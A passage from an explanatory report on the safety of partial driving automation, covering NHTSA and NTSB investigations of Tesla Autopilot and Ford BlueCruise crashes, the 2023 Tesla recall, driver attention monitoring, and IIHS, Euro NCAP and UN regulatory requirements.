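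Tesla later improved the vision software and made the hands-off warnings come sooner, according to GlobalSpec. The NTSB made nine recommendations, including an evaluation of whether Autopilot's limits, its foreseeable misuse and its ability to run on roads it was not designed for posed an unreasonable risk (CollisionWeek lists all nine). NHTSA began a similar evaluation the following year.

### 956 Autopilot crashes

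NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 because of crashes at scenes where first responders were working. The investigation became an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022 and ended in April 2024. By then the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

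| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering had switched off Autosteer but not cruise control | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
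| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the case, bases its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. In 256 of these, or 55%, the car left the road after losing grip or steering assistance. Yet all 13 fatal crashes were frontal collisions. In the crashes that the agency examined most closely, it counted 49 injuries in 143 frontal collisions and four in 108 road departures. Much of the difference may arise because a car that drifts off the road often scrapes along a barrier, whereas one that runs into a stopped lorry loses most of its speed at once.

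These proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind of crash is on the road. Frontal collisions made up 57% of the relevant crashes in the detailed review, which ran from 2018 to August 2022, but only 31% in the following year, when the agency relied on crashes Tesla reported under the Standing General Order. Tesla also receives automatic alerts mainly for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, so minor road departures are probably missing from both sets.

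The evidence on attention is stronger because it comes from the details of individual crashes. For 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5–10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2–5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

Most drivers made little use of this time. Among 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered only in that last second. In one fatal crash, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of an articulated lorry turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

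The sample includes only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who responded in time to avoid one. The 82% is therefore not the share of Autopilot users who fail to brake. This limit does not weaken the agency's main finding that these drivers had met the car's requirements for staying engaged and still did not react to hazards in plain view.

### Switching off the steering without noticing

The 111 override crashes are the most relevant to steering assistance. If the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer switches off, but Autopilot's adaptive cruise control stays on. The car keeps maintaining its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, so it still seems to be driving itself, although nobody is steering.

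NHTSA describes two ways this led to a crash. Some drivers made one steering input above the override threshold, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Others made several smaller inputs that together changed the car's direction. Of the 55 override crashes in the detailed review, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering assistance stopped.

That fits the earlier calculations of how soon a car leaves its lane once the assistance stops steering. A driver who believes the system is still steering may not realize it has stopped before the car leaves the lane.

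The logs record force on the wheel but don't show whether drivers meant to switch Autosteer off, and NHTSA writes only that these drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" done so. Some may have been responding to a reminder. Autopilot asks drivers to show that they are holding the wheel by applying a little force to it, and applying too much cancels the steering. The agency does not say how many of the crashes began this way.

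The rival systems that NHTSA tested avoided much of the problem by suspending lane centering while the driver steered and then resuming it automatically. With that design, an accidental tug on the wheel interrupts assistance briefly instead of turning it off. Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering before giving way, which the agency thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving at all.

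Another solution would be to cancel the cruise control together with the steering assistance, so that the driver would feel the car begin to slow. This would follow Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, but drivers who override the steering on purpose, for instance to change lanes in heavy traffic, would find the loss of speed a nuisance.

### Slippery roads

In the 145 low-traction crashes, the cars lost grip, often on wet roads, and then directional control. They generally left their lanes almost immediately, and many hit a barrier. Tesla had advised owners not to use Autopilot in such conditions, but the software allowed it.

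Quick reactions would have saved few of these drivers. Once the tyres are sliding, a driver who takes the wheel has to correct an unexpected skid at a speed set by the cruise control. Drivers have a better chance of avoiding the crash if they notice the rain minutes earlier and either slow down or switch the system off. The crashes show that a warning in the manual did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on wet roads. Whether Autopilot makes skidding more likely is unknown, because people who steer by hand also skid on wet roads and the agency had no comparable count for them.

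### The 2023 recall and whether it worked

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA went further and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and the confidence it invited by being easy to switch on and having strong control over the steering.

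The remedy was a software update that Tesla sent to the cars. Teslarati reported that its changes included added checks for drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approaching traffic controls, and that it could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025.

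On the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency had found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall. In the agency's tests with the camera obscured, warnings started no sooner after the update than before it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

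The 20 crashes in a little over four months are not comparable with the 216 relevant crashes that the supplementary review had found in about a year, because the cars received the update gradually and the 20 were only those that NHTSA knew about when it opened the case. None of the 20 involved a recorded injury. The inquiry appears to be still open, and the doubts about the remedy remain allegations until NHTSA closes it.

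### Two Fords and three stopped vehicles

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. The NTSB investigated both crashes and published its report in March 2026.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
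| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Struck first | Honda CR-V in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra in the left lane, behind a disabled Toyota Prius |
| Sight line | 1,300 ft (396 m), about 12 s | At least 524 ft (160 m), about 5 s |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Killed | Honda driver | Drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at the car's centre screen, for 1 to 1.6 s at a time. He glanced at the road three times, for a total of about a second, and the last glance lasted 0.2 s. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The NTSB determined that he failed to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation system, and that his distraction stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise.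 A contributing factor was that the car could not detect and respond to the Honda. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit.

The driver could probably use only part of those twelve seconds, because a stopped car at night looks much like a moving one until its image begins to grow. The image of a car *w* metres wide grows at about *wv*/*d*² radians per second, where *v* is the closing speed and *d* the distance. If a driver notices growth of 0.003 radians per second, a commonly used threshold, a Honda 1.75 m wide would have been recognisable as an obstacle from about 140 m away, or 4.2 s before impact. The approaching car would need about 70 m to stop under hard braking at 8 m/s², which leaves the driver roughly two seconds to react.

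An attentive driver could therefore have stopped or swerved, though with a much smaller margin than the sight line suggests. Another driver did narrowly avoid the same Honda shortly before the crash by changing lanes quickly. She was not using cruise control in her Chevrolet, and she did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda.

In Philadelphia, the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of the Prius. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and had also used cannabis at some point. Her eyes were directed ahead for the last five seconds, but a photograph from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB said she failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by the phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance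 on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed management with the hands-free system also contributed.

With the same hard braking, a driver who recognised the Elantra as soon as it came into view would have had 2.9 s to react at 72 mph and 6.7 s at the posted limit of 45 mph. A third car, a Hyundai Genesis, had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes, so its conclusion that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity" to avoid the crash is less secure than the same conclusion about the San Antonio crash.

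The Philadelphia case is also weaker evidence about automation, because a driver that drunk might well have crashed while steering by hand. The San Antonio case is more troubling. The driver was sober, knew the system, had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and was only reading a map on the car's screen.

### Why a car that steers well can hit a stopped one

In both crashes, the lane lines were visible and lane centering kept the Fords between them. But steering along a lane and detecting an obstacle in it are separate tasks, and a system can do one well and the other poorly. Lane centering also steers the car toward anything in the middle of the lane and gives the driver little reason to watch the road.

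Two other functions might have slowed the cars. Adaptive cruise control did not, because both cars were travelling above 65 mph, the speed at which it stops responding to stationary vehicles. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it acts only when combined radar and camera data identify the object as a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of systems to reach that confidence at high speed, at night and with a stationary target.

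Data from the Philadelphia car show that two seconds before impact, with the Elantra 64 m ahead, it registered only a moving vehicle in the next lane, probably the Genesis. For more than a second after that, it reported no vehicle in its path. It registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 s before impact, at a distance of 15 m, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. Full braking from that moment would have reduced the speed only to about 63 mph. The equivalent module in the San Antonio car stored nothing, perhaps because the crash cut its power, so nobody knows whether or how that car's sensors registered the Honda.

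Makers set the threshold high so that cars don't brake for radar reflections from signs and bridges and risk being hit from behind. NHTSA has also looked into such unnecessary braking. Tesla owners complained that their cars suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on fast roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA identified no collisions and closed its evaluation of 695,000 cars in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard.

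Comparing the harm from false braking with the three deaths in two Ford crashes is not a fair test of whether makers have been too afraid of false braking, because drivers could cancel it with the accelerator and typically did. A car that braked for every doubtful reflection would brake falsely far more often, sometimes with a lorry close behind it. Better long-range sensing would reduce both false braking and missed obstacles, whereas changing the braking threshold reduces one but increases the other.

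### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require cars with partial automation to notify their makers of serious crashes.
- It should require these cars to record what their systems were doing.
- It should require driver monitoring that can limit disengagement and misuse.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that suit what each system can do.
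- Ford should improve BlueCruise's monitoring of the driver in new cars.
- Ford should make BlueCruise in new cars depend on emergency braking being switched on, and should limit speeding.

Making emergency braking compulsory would not have changed these two crashes, because both drivers had left it on and it never activated. The speed limit recommendation is more relevant. Ford's speed-limit function lets drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit. If the Philadelphia car had detected the 45 mph signs, the function would have allowed at most 65 mph. But the car's map still had the old 55 mph limit, which would have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record whether the function was on, and BlueCruise works without it.

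The third fatal crash in Ford's reports to NHTSA involved a 2021 F-150 pickup. These reports show that a crash met the filing criteria, not that the system caused it.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021, so its Full Self-Driving system depends on cameras alone. Full Self-Driving, which Tesla now labels "Supervised", also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals, but it is still Level 2. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened an evaluation of whether the system could detect when conditions had degraded its camera images.

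NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust and mist, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified in Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. As in the Mountain View crash, the car kept driving normally, so the supervising driver had little warning that its detection had failed.

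Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates glare problems, but the agency did not know when the company had deployed it or in which cars.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case, which now covers 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect the loss of visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026), which is also Koopman's condition. The agency has raised concerns but has not found a defect. The rate of such incidents cannot be estimated from the nine identified among millions of cars, and NHTSA suspects there were others that were missed because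 of gaps in Tesla's records.

### A driver's foot in Katy

The best-known case of 2026 turned out to involve a different kind of override. On the evening of 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the driver told the police he had engaged Autopilot.

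According to vehicle data in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street has a speed limit of 30 mph and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on and was traveling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

These preliminary facts support Tesla's account that the driver's action caused the crash, but they do not show why he pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake, misunderstood what the car would do while he held it down, or accelerated on purpose, and each explanation would call for a different remedy. Texas prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy News, but a charge is only an allegation.

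The crash is poor evidence about whether people can supervise automated steering, because the car was following the driver's pedal input. It does show a limit of the principle that a driver must always be able to override the system, which protects people from the car's mistakes, such as the one in Mountain View, but not from the driver's.

NHTSA has opened its own special investigation of the Katy crash. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 such investigations into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance, and about two dozen deaths were reported in those crashes, Shepardson writes. The NTSB expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, so it may not determine a probable cause until mid-2027 or later.

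## How cars check that the driver is watching, and how well the checks work

Many of the drivers in these crashes had passed their car's attention checks. Cars make these checks with steering sensors that detect whether the driver is holding the wheel and a camera that estimates where the driver is looking.

### What the sensors measure

The cheapest check uses the torque sensor already in electric power steering. It measures how hard the driver twists the wheel, and the software treats a twist as a sign that a hand is on the wheel. On a straight road, the sensor may not detect a driver who rests both hands lightly on the wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. He may have held the wheel for longer without being detected, so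 the car had little evidence of what he was doing.

A touch sensor in the steering wheel rim detects a hand by its effect on an electric field, so it can register a light grip. Euro NCAP gives no points for hand monitoring to systems that rely on steering torque alone. But a touch sensor does not monitor the driver's eyes.

In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on the steering column. Its software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. The driver counts as attentive only when the gaze is assigned to the windscreen. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 7 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen but 7 m, or roughly two lanes, 100 m away. The camera can therefore show that a driver is facing the road, but not whether the driver is looking at the stopped car ahead or at a lorry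 two lanes away.

Drivers can look away by turning their head or by moving mainly their eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements. A camera that tracks only the head misses most lizard movements.

Neither method measures whether the driver is ready to act. Several of the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track did not expect to have to steer, but a hand sensor and a camera could still have passed them.

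The checks can also miss drowsiness. The Mach-E's camera monitors only for distraction. A separate function detects drowsiness from the way the driver steers, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand. It is not useful during lane centering, which makes the drive more monotonous.

### How far the car travels before an alert

United Nations Regulation No. 79 limits how long a car with lane centering can wait before warning a driver whose hands are off the wheel. The table shows the limits from the regulation's 2018 text, along with the times for BlueCruise's alerts to drivers who look away from the road. The distances assume a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h).

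| Step | Time since the driver let go or looked away | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation 79, hands off the wheel** | | |
| Picture telling the driver to hold the wheel | 15 s at the latest | 450 m |
| Hands or wheel in the picture turn red, and a warning sounds | 30 s at the latest | 900 m |
| Lane centering switches off, and a different emergency sound starts | 60 s at the latest | 1,800 m |
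| **BlueCruise, eyes off the road** | | |
| First alert | 5 s | 150 m |
| Chime added, if the first alert was only visual | 8 s | 240 m |

Carmakers may give the hands-off warning earlier than the regulation requires, but BlueCruise in its hands-on mode also waits 15 s. Its first alert for looking away from the road is only visual if the driver is looking at the instrument display, and otherwise includes a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. It then brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

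These times are long compared with the second or two that a driver has to correct the steering. Suppose a driver looks at the centre screen for the full 5 s before an alert comes, and lane centering fails at a random moment during that time in a bend with a radius of 900 m. As calculated earlier, the driver has 1.1 s to start correcting. A driver who responded instantly to the alert would be too late in 78% of cases, and one who took 1 s to respond would be too late in 98%.

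An alert like this helps mainly by discouraging long glances. It seldom saves a driver from a steering error that happens during a glance, so the important evidence is how drivers behave over weeks of use.

As its last step, the 2018 text of the regulation requires the car to stop steering after the driver has ignored a minute of warnings, even though that driver may be asleep or ill. In the 900 m bend, the car would cross the lane line about 1.3 s later, with the emergency sound still playing. BlueCruise slows the car instead, which is much safer for someone who cannot respond.

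### The NTSB's tests of Ford's monitor

The NTSB found two weaknesses in the monitor after the BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

The timer measured only continuous looks away from the road, and any look back, even for 0.2 s, normally reset it to zero. In the San Antonio car, each of the driver's brief glances at the road restarted the count, although none lasted long enough for him to recognise the stopped Honda. He received alerts 29 and 8 s before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 s.

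A monitor that added up short glances would probably have warned him more often, but it might not have prevented the crash, since the alert 8 s before impact had not kept his attention on the road.

The other weakness concerns objects between the driver and the windscreen. In November 2024, investigators tested a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford simulated an active monitor and connected a screen that showed how the system classified each look. A volunteer then looked at marks on and just below the windscreen, and at a phone in his forward line of sight.

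The system classified 12 of the 13 looks at marks correctly and one inconsistently. It classified both looks at the phone as looks at the road. The camera could track the driver's eyes but could not detect the object in front of them. The NTSB concluded that this limitation would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without getting an alert.

The test showed that such mistakes can happen, but one volunteer, one car and 15 looks are too few to estimate how often they happen on the road. The camera's view caused the mistakes, not anything peculiar to the volunteer. The NTSB still considers Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring better than torque monitoring alone. It wants new cars to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road.

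### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) rates how well a system keeps drivers engaged and discourages misuse. It covers seven categories and adds demerits for each weakness.

| Category | What earns a "good" | Demerits for a "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Tracks eyes, head and hands | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert at once within 10 s, then a third kind or slowing within 20 s | 30 |
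| Emergency steps | Starts to slow within 35 s, calls for help, and stays locked for the rest of the drive | 30 |
| Automatic lane changes | Only if the driver starts or confirms them | 5 |
| Moving off after a stop | Not after a long stop or with the driver looking away | 5 |
| Shared steering | Lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane | 10 |
| Safety features | Needs a fastened seat belt, automatic braking and lane departure prevention | 50 |

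A total of up to 9 demerits is "good", 10 to 29 "acceptable", 30 to 49 "marginal" and anything higher "poor". For most tests, IIHS makes three runs and counts the worst. It also checks whether the system detects a blocked camera view or an attempt to defeat the hand sensor.

The IIHS emergency steps differ from the last step in Regulation 79. IIHS wants the car to keep steering until the driver has taken over, and only then to lock the driver out of the assistance system.

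In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of partial driving automation safeguards in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). It rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable system was Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive, and the marginal ones were General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot were among the poor ones.

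The overall rating is a rough guide to how well a car monitors its driver. A system that tracks the driver perfectly will still be rated poor overall if it does badly on safety features. Ford, for example, is marked down on safety features because it lets drivers switch off automatic braking while using BlueCruise. A system that tracks only one of eyes, head and hands gets 15 demerits, but it will still be rated acceptable if it is otherwise faultless.

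This may help explain why the NTSB says that IIHS rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other makers' systems. The overall rating of poor hardly supports that claim, although BlueCruise may have done better in some categories.

IIHS tests on straight roads in daylight and good weather, and the driver wears no sunglasses in tests that track the eyes. The ratings show which safeguards a car has under easy conditions, not how many crashes those safeguards prevent.

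### Euro NCAP's 2026 requirements

In Europe, driver monitoring now affects a new car's star rating. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts are worth 25 points from 2026, up from 2. The change is part of what Euro NCAP (2025) calls its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009.

The Driver Engagement protocol defines the driver's state mostly by time:

| State | Definition | Points |
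|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of between 3 and 4 s | 5 |
| Short distractions | 10 s of looking away within 30 s | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone | 5 |
| Impairment | Risky drowsiness, or the effects of alcohol or drugs | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 s | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 s or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive | No look at the road within 3 s of a warning, or eyes closed for 6 s or more | 2 |

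The definition of short distractions addresses the weakness exposed in San Antonio, because looking away for 14 to 20 s in a 30 s period is well over the limit. More demanding phone tests include some phone positions close to the driver's view of the road.

To earn full points, a car must generally warn a distracted driver and also make its collision warning or automatic braking act at least 0.2 s earlier. At 30 m/s, this gains 6 m. The allowance is modest, since supervising drivers in Shen's crosswind experiment took almost 0.6 s longer to start steering than those who drove by hand. The car can also earn points for making lane departure prevention more sensitive when the driver looks away.

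The monitor has to work for young and old drivers, for all skin tones, by day and night, and with a face mask or a long beard. These requirements are useful because a monitor that works poorly for some people protects them less and gives them more false alarms. If dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car only has to inform the driver. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which submits a file on the system's performance. The test laboratory then checks a sample of the claims.

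Euro NCAP also grades partial automation under a separate protocol. The system must switch off within 10 s if the driver monitor stops working. A carmaker may let drivers look away for longer when lane centering is on, for example 4.5 s instead of 3 s, but the ordinary limit must still apply in at least one kind of demanding situation, such as complex traffic.

The longer limit is reasonable if each glance away is less dangerous while the car is steering, which is probably true on an easy road. It is harder to justify for silent failures, which can occur on a road where neither the driver nor the software detects any difficulty. The extra 1.5 s is about as long as the whole margin in a gentle motorway bend.

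A car that offers partial automation gets driver monitoring points in its star rating only if it earns at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for shared steering in the separate grading. Carmakers therefore have a reason to improve the safeguards even if few buyers look up the grade.

### Whether alerts and lockouts change behavior

The best field evidence is the month-long Tesla trial by Mueller and colleagues, in which drivers learned to respond to the car's reminders just in time. Drivers received an average of about 21 reminders an hour, assuming a speed of 30 m/s.

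These drivers treated the reminder as a signal to touch the wheel. Reminding people about their hands produces more hand movements but doesn't guarantee more attention to the road. A camera-based system prompts drivers to look at the road, which is more useful, but they can learn to satisfy it with brief looks if those reset the timer. The trial had no group without reminders, so we do not know how inattentive these drivers would have become without them.

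Reminders to watch the road did not prevent every crash on the Gothenburg test track. They could bring drivers' eyes back to the road but could not correct a driver's belief that the car would steer around the obstacle.

A lockout also penalizes the driver by taking the system away for a while. One driver in the Tesla trial accounted for most of the lockouts, so losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently did not deter that driver. The other 13 drivers had only four lockouts between them. The threat may have deterred them, or they might never have ignored so many reminders anyway, but the numbers are too small to show which.

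Euro NCAP offers a 4-point bonus for cars that lock the driver out after three distractions within 30 minutes. However, the total is capped at 20 points, all of which a car can earn from the distraction tests alone, so a car with full marks in those tests gains nothing by adding a lockout.

A lockout is also a poor remedy for sleepiness, because it makes a tired person steer by hand. The Driver Engagement protocol gives credit to cars that switch on lane centering and adaptive cruise control when the driver falls asleep. This is sensible in an emergency because a sleeping driver, unlike a distracted one, cannot look up and take over, so the car needs to keep steering until the driver wakes or the car has stopped.

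### Sharing the steering

A carmaker can give drivers more to do instead of detecting when they are inattentive. In shared or "cooperative" steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while the assistance stays on.

IIHS tests how lane centering responds to the driver's steering by having a driver steer to within 30 cm of a lane line and stay there for at least 5 s. It rates a system good if lane centering stays on throughout, and poor if the driver has to switch it back on afterwards. With a system that has to be switched back on, people may not realize that nobody is steering, as in the Autopilot override crashes.

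Euro NCAP also measures the force, using a robot that steers at 72 km/h as if to avoid a pothole and then as if to move partly into the next lane. A car earns full points for steering effort if the torque stays at or below 2.5 newton metres, or if lane centering adds no more than a third to the normal effort. Regulation 79 allows 50 newtons, or about 9.5 newton metres, so a legal car can still resist the driver's steering quite strongly.

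The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that give way more easily when the driver steers. These systems keep the car centred in its lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the steering is imperfect.

Shared steering leaves less room for error. In the 900 m bend, a car 0.3 m off centre towards the outside reaches the lane line 1.1 s after a loss of steering, compared with 1.3 s from the centre. If shared steering removed about half of the extra delay that Shen found in supervising drivers, it would more than make up for this lost time. No trial described here has measured this trade-off directly.

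The IIHS owner survey and the Volvo trial support the same conclusion, but only weakly, because the groups they compared differed in ways other than their cars' steering.

Shared steering does little for a driver whose hands are off the wheel. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. Hands-free systems therefore depend more on the camera.

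### The annoyance objection

Frequent alerts may irritate drivers so much that they switch the system off. This worry is reasonable because many of the cars in the dealership survey that could only warn about lane departures had the warning switched off, though those warnings were about drifting rather than inattention.

The effect on safety depends on what annoyed drivers switch off. Crash statistics give little reason to expect more crashes if a driver turns off lane centering and steers by hand. Also turning off lane departure prevention would do more harm, because that system modestly reduces road departures. The worst case would be a driver turning off only the monitor while the car keeps steering. Euro NCAP guards against this by requiring the monitor to come on whenever the driver activates partial automation, even if the driver had turned it off for manual driving.

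Some people who would be distracted or drowsy whether or not the car was steering may be safer with lane centering on, so alerts that lead them to stop using it could do harm. Nobody has shown how many such drivers there are or how many alerts it would take to make them stop. The volunteers in the Tesla trial tolerated a reminder every few minutes, but they were in a month-long study, and an owner might be less patient.

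Drivers accept an alert more easily when they are reading a message than when they are checking a mirror, so the objection does not apply equally to every alert. A car can earn full points from Euro NCAP without warning drivers when they look at the mirrors or instruments. If the car also intervenes, it may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged the first. This will reduce irritation, but it also removes the reminder for a driver who keeps looking away.

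A reliable camera can make other systems less annoying. If the driver is watching the road while moving towards a lane line, the car can treat the movement as deliberate and hold back its warning. It can also correct the steering sooner when the driver is looking down. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the highest ratings require the assistance to adjust its sensitivity to the driver's state in this way.

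Euro NCAP's testers also judge how the alerts behave on real roads. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a car can lose the points for a feature if it causes serious problems with driver acceptance. This gives carmakers a reason to reduce false alarms, but it could also tempt them to make the monitor too lenient, unless the laboratories check just as carefully for the distractions it misses.

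## What the rules allow and the dispute over hands-free steering

Unlike a Euro NCAP rating, type approval is mandatory for selling a car in Europe. It is a national authority's certificate that the model meets the legal requirements. Most of the requirements for steering assistance come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. The United States and China apply their own rules instead.

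### Regulation 79 and its categories

Regulation 79 deals with steering equipment. It sorts automatic steering by how much the car does without a command from the driver.

| Function | What it does | Requirements in the 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering | Steers briefly, for example to stop a lane departure or counter a gust of wind | Yes |
| Category A | Parks or manoeuvres at up to 10 km/h | Yes |
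| Category B1 | Helps the driver stay in the lane | Yes, including hands-off warnings |
| Category B2 | Keeps the lane for long periods with no further command | None |
| Category C | Makes a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, when the driver commands it | Yes, for motorway-type roads |
| Category D | Proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the driver to confirm it | None |
| Category E | Keeps choosing and making manoeuvres with no further command | None |

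Lane departure prevention counts as corrective steering. If the car corrects its path twice within three minutes and the driver hasn't steered, it must sound a warning. This helps when the driver has fallen asleep and the car keeps drifting.

Carmakers had no ordinary way to get approval for systems in the categories without requirements. Lane centering had to qualify as B1, whose numerical caps and hands-off warnings apply however well the car steers. A carmaker that wanted to sell hands-free steering in Europe needed an exemption, as Ford did for BlueCruise.

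### What Regulation 171 demands

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has offered a broader route to approval since 22 September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises. It sets general requirements instead of a separate set for each kind of manoeuvre. The approval authority audits the maker's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads.

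Carmakers can still choose to follow the older Regulation 79 for lane centering, even when cruise control is on at the same time. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed limiting that choice by requiring any car with B2 or E functions to meet the amended Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), a record kept by a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The wording of each duty matters because a system "shall" do some things but only "shall aim to" do others. A car shall stay in its lane up to the lateral acceleration its maker declares, and it must be able to slow down for bends. The requirement to slow down addresses the failure that Paula and colleagues reproduced in their simulator, provided the car recognises the bend in time.

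The requirement for the system to recognise its own limits is weaker, because the system need only aim to detect them. Where it cannot detect a limit, the maker must document this and satisfy the authority that safety does not suffer. A car that follows a tar seam as if it were a lane marking, without detecting the error, can therefore comply with the regulation if the maker has convinced the authority that the driver will cope.

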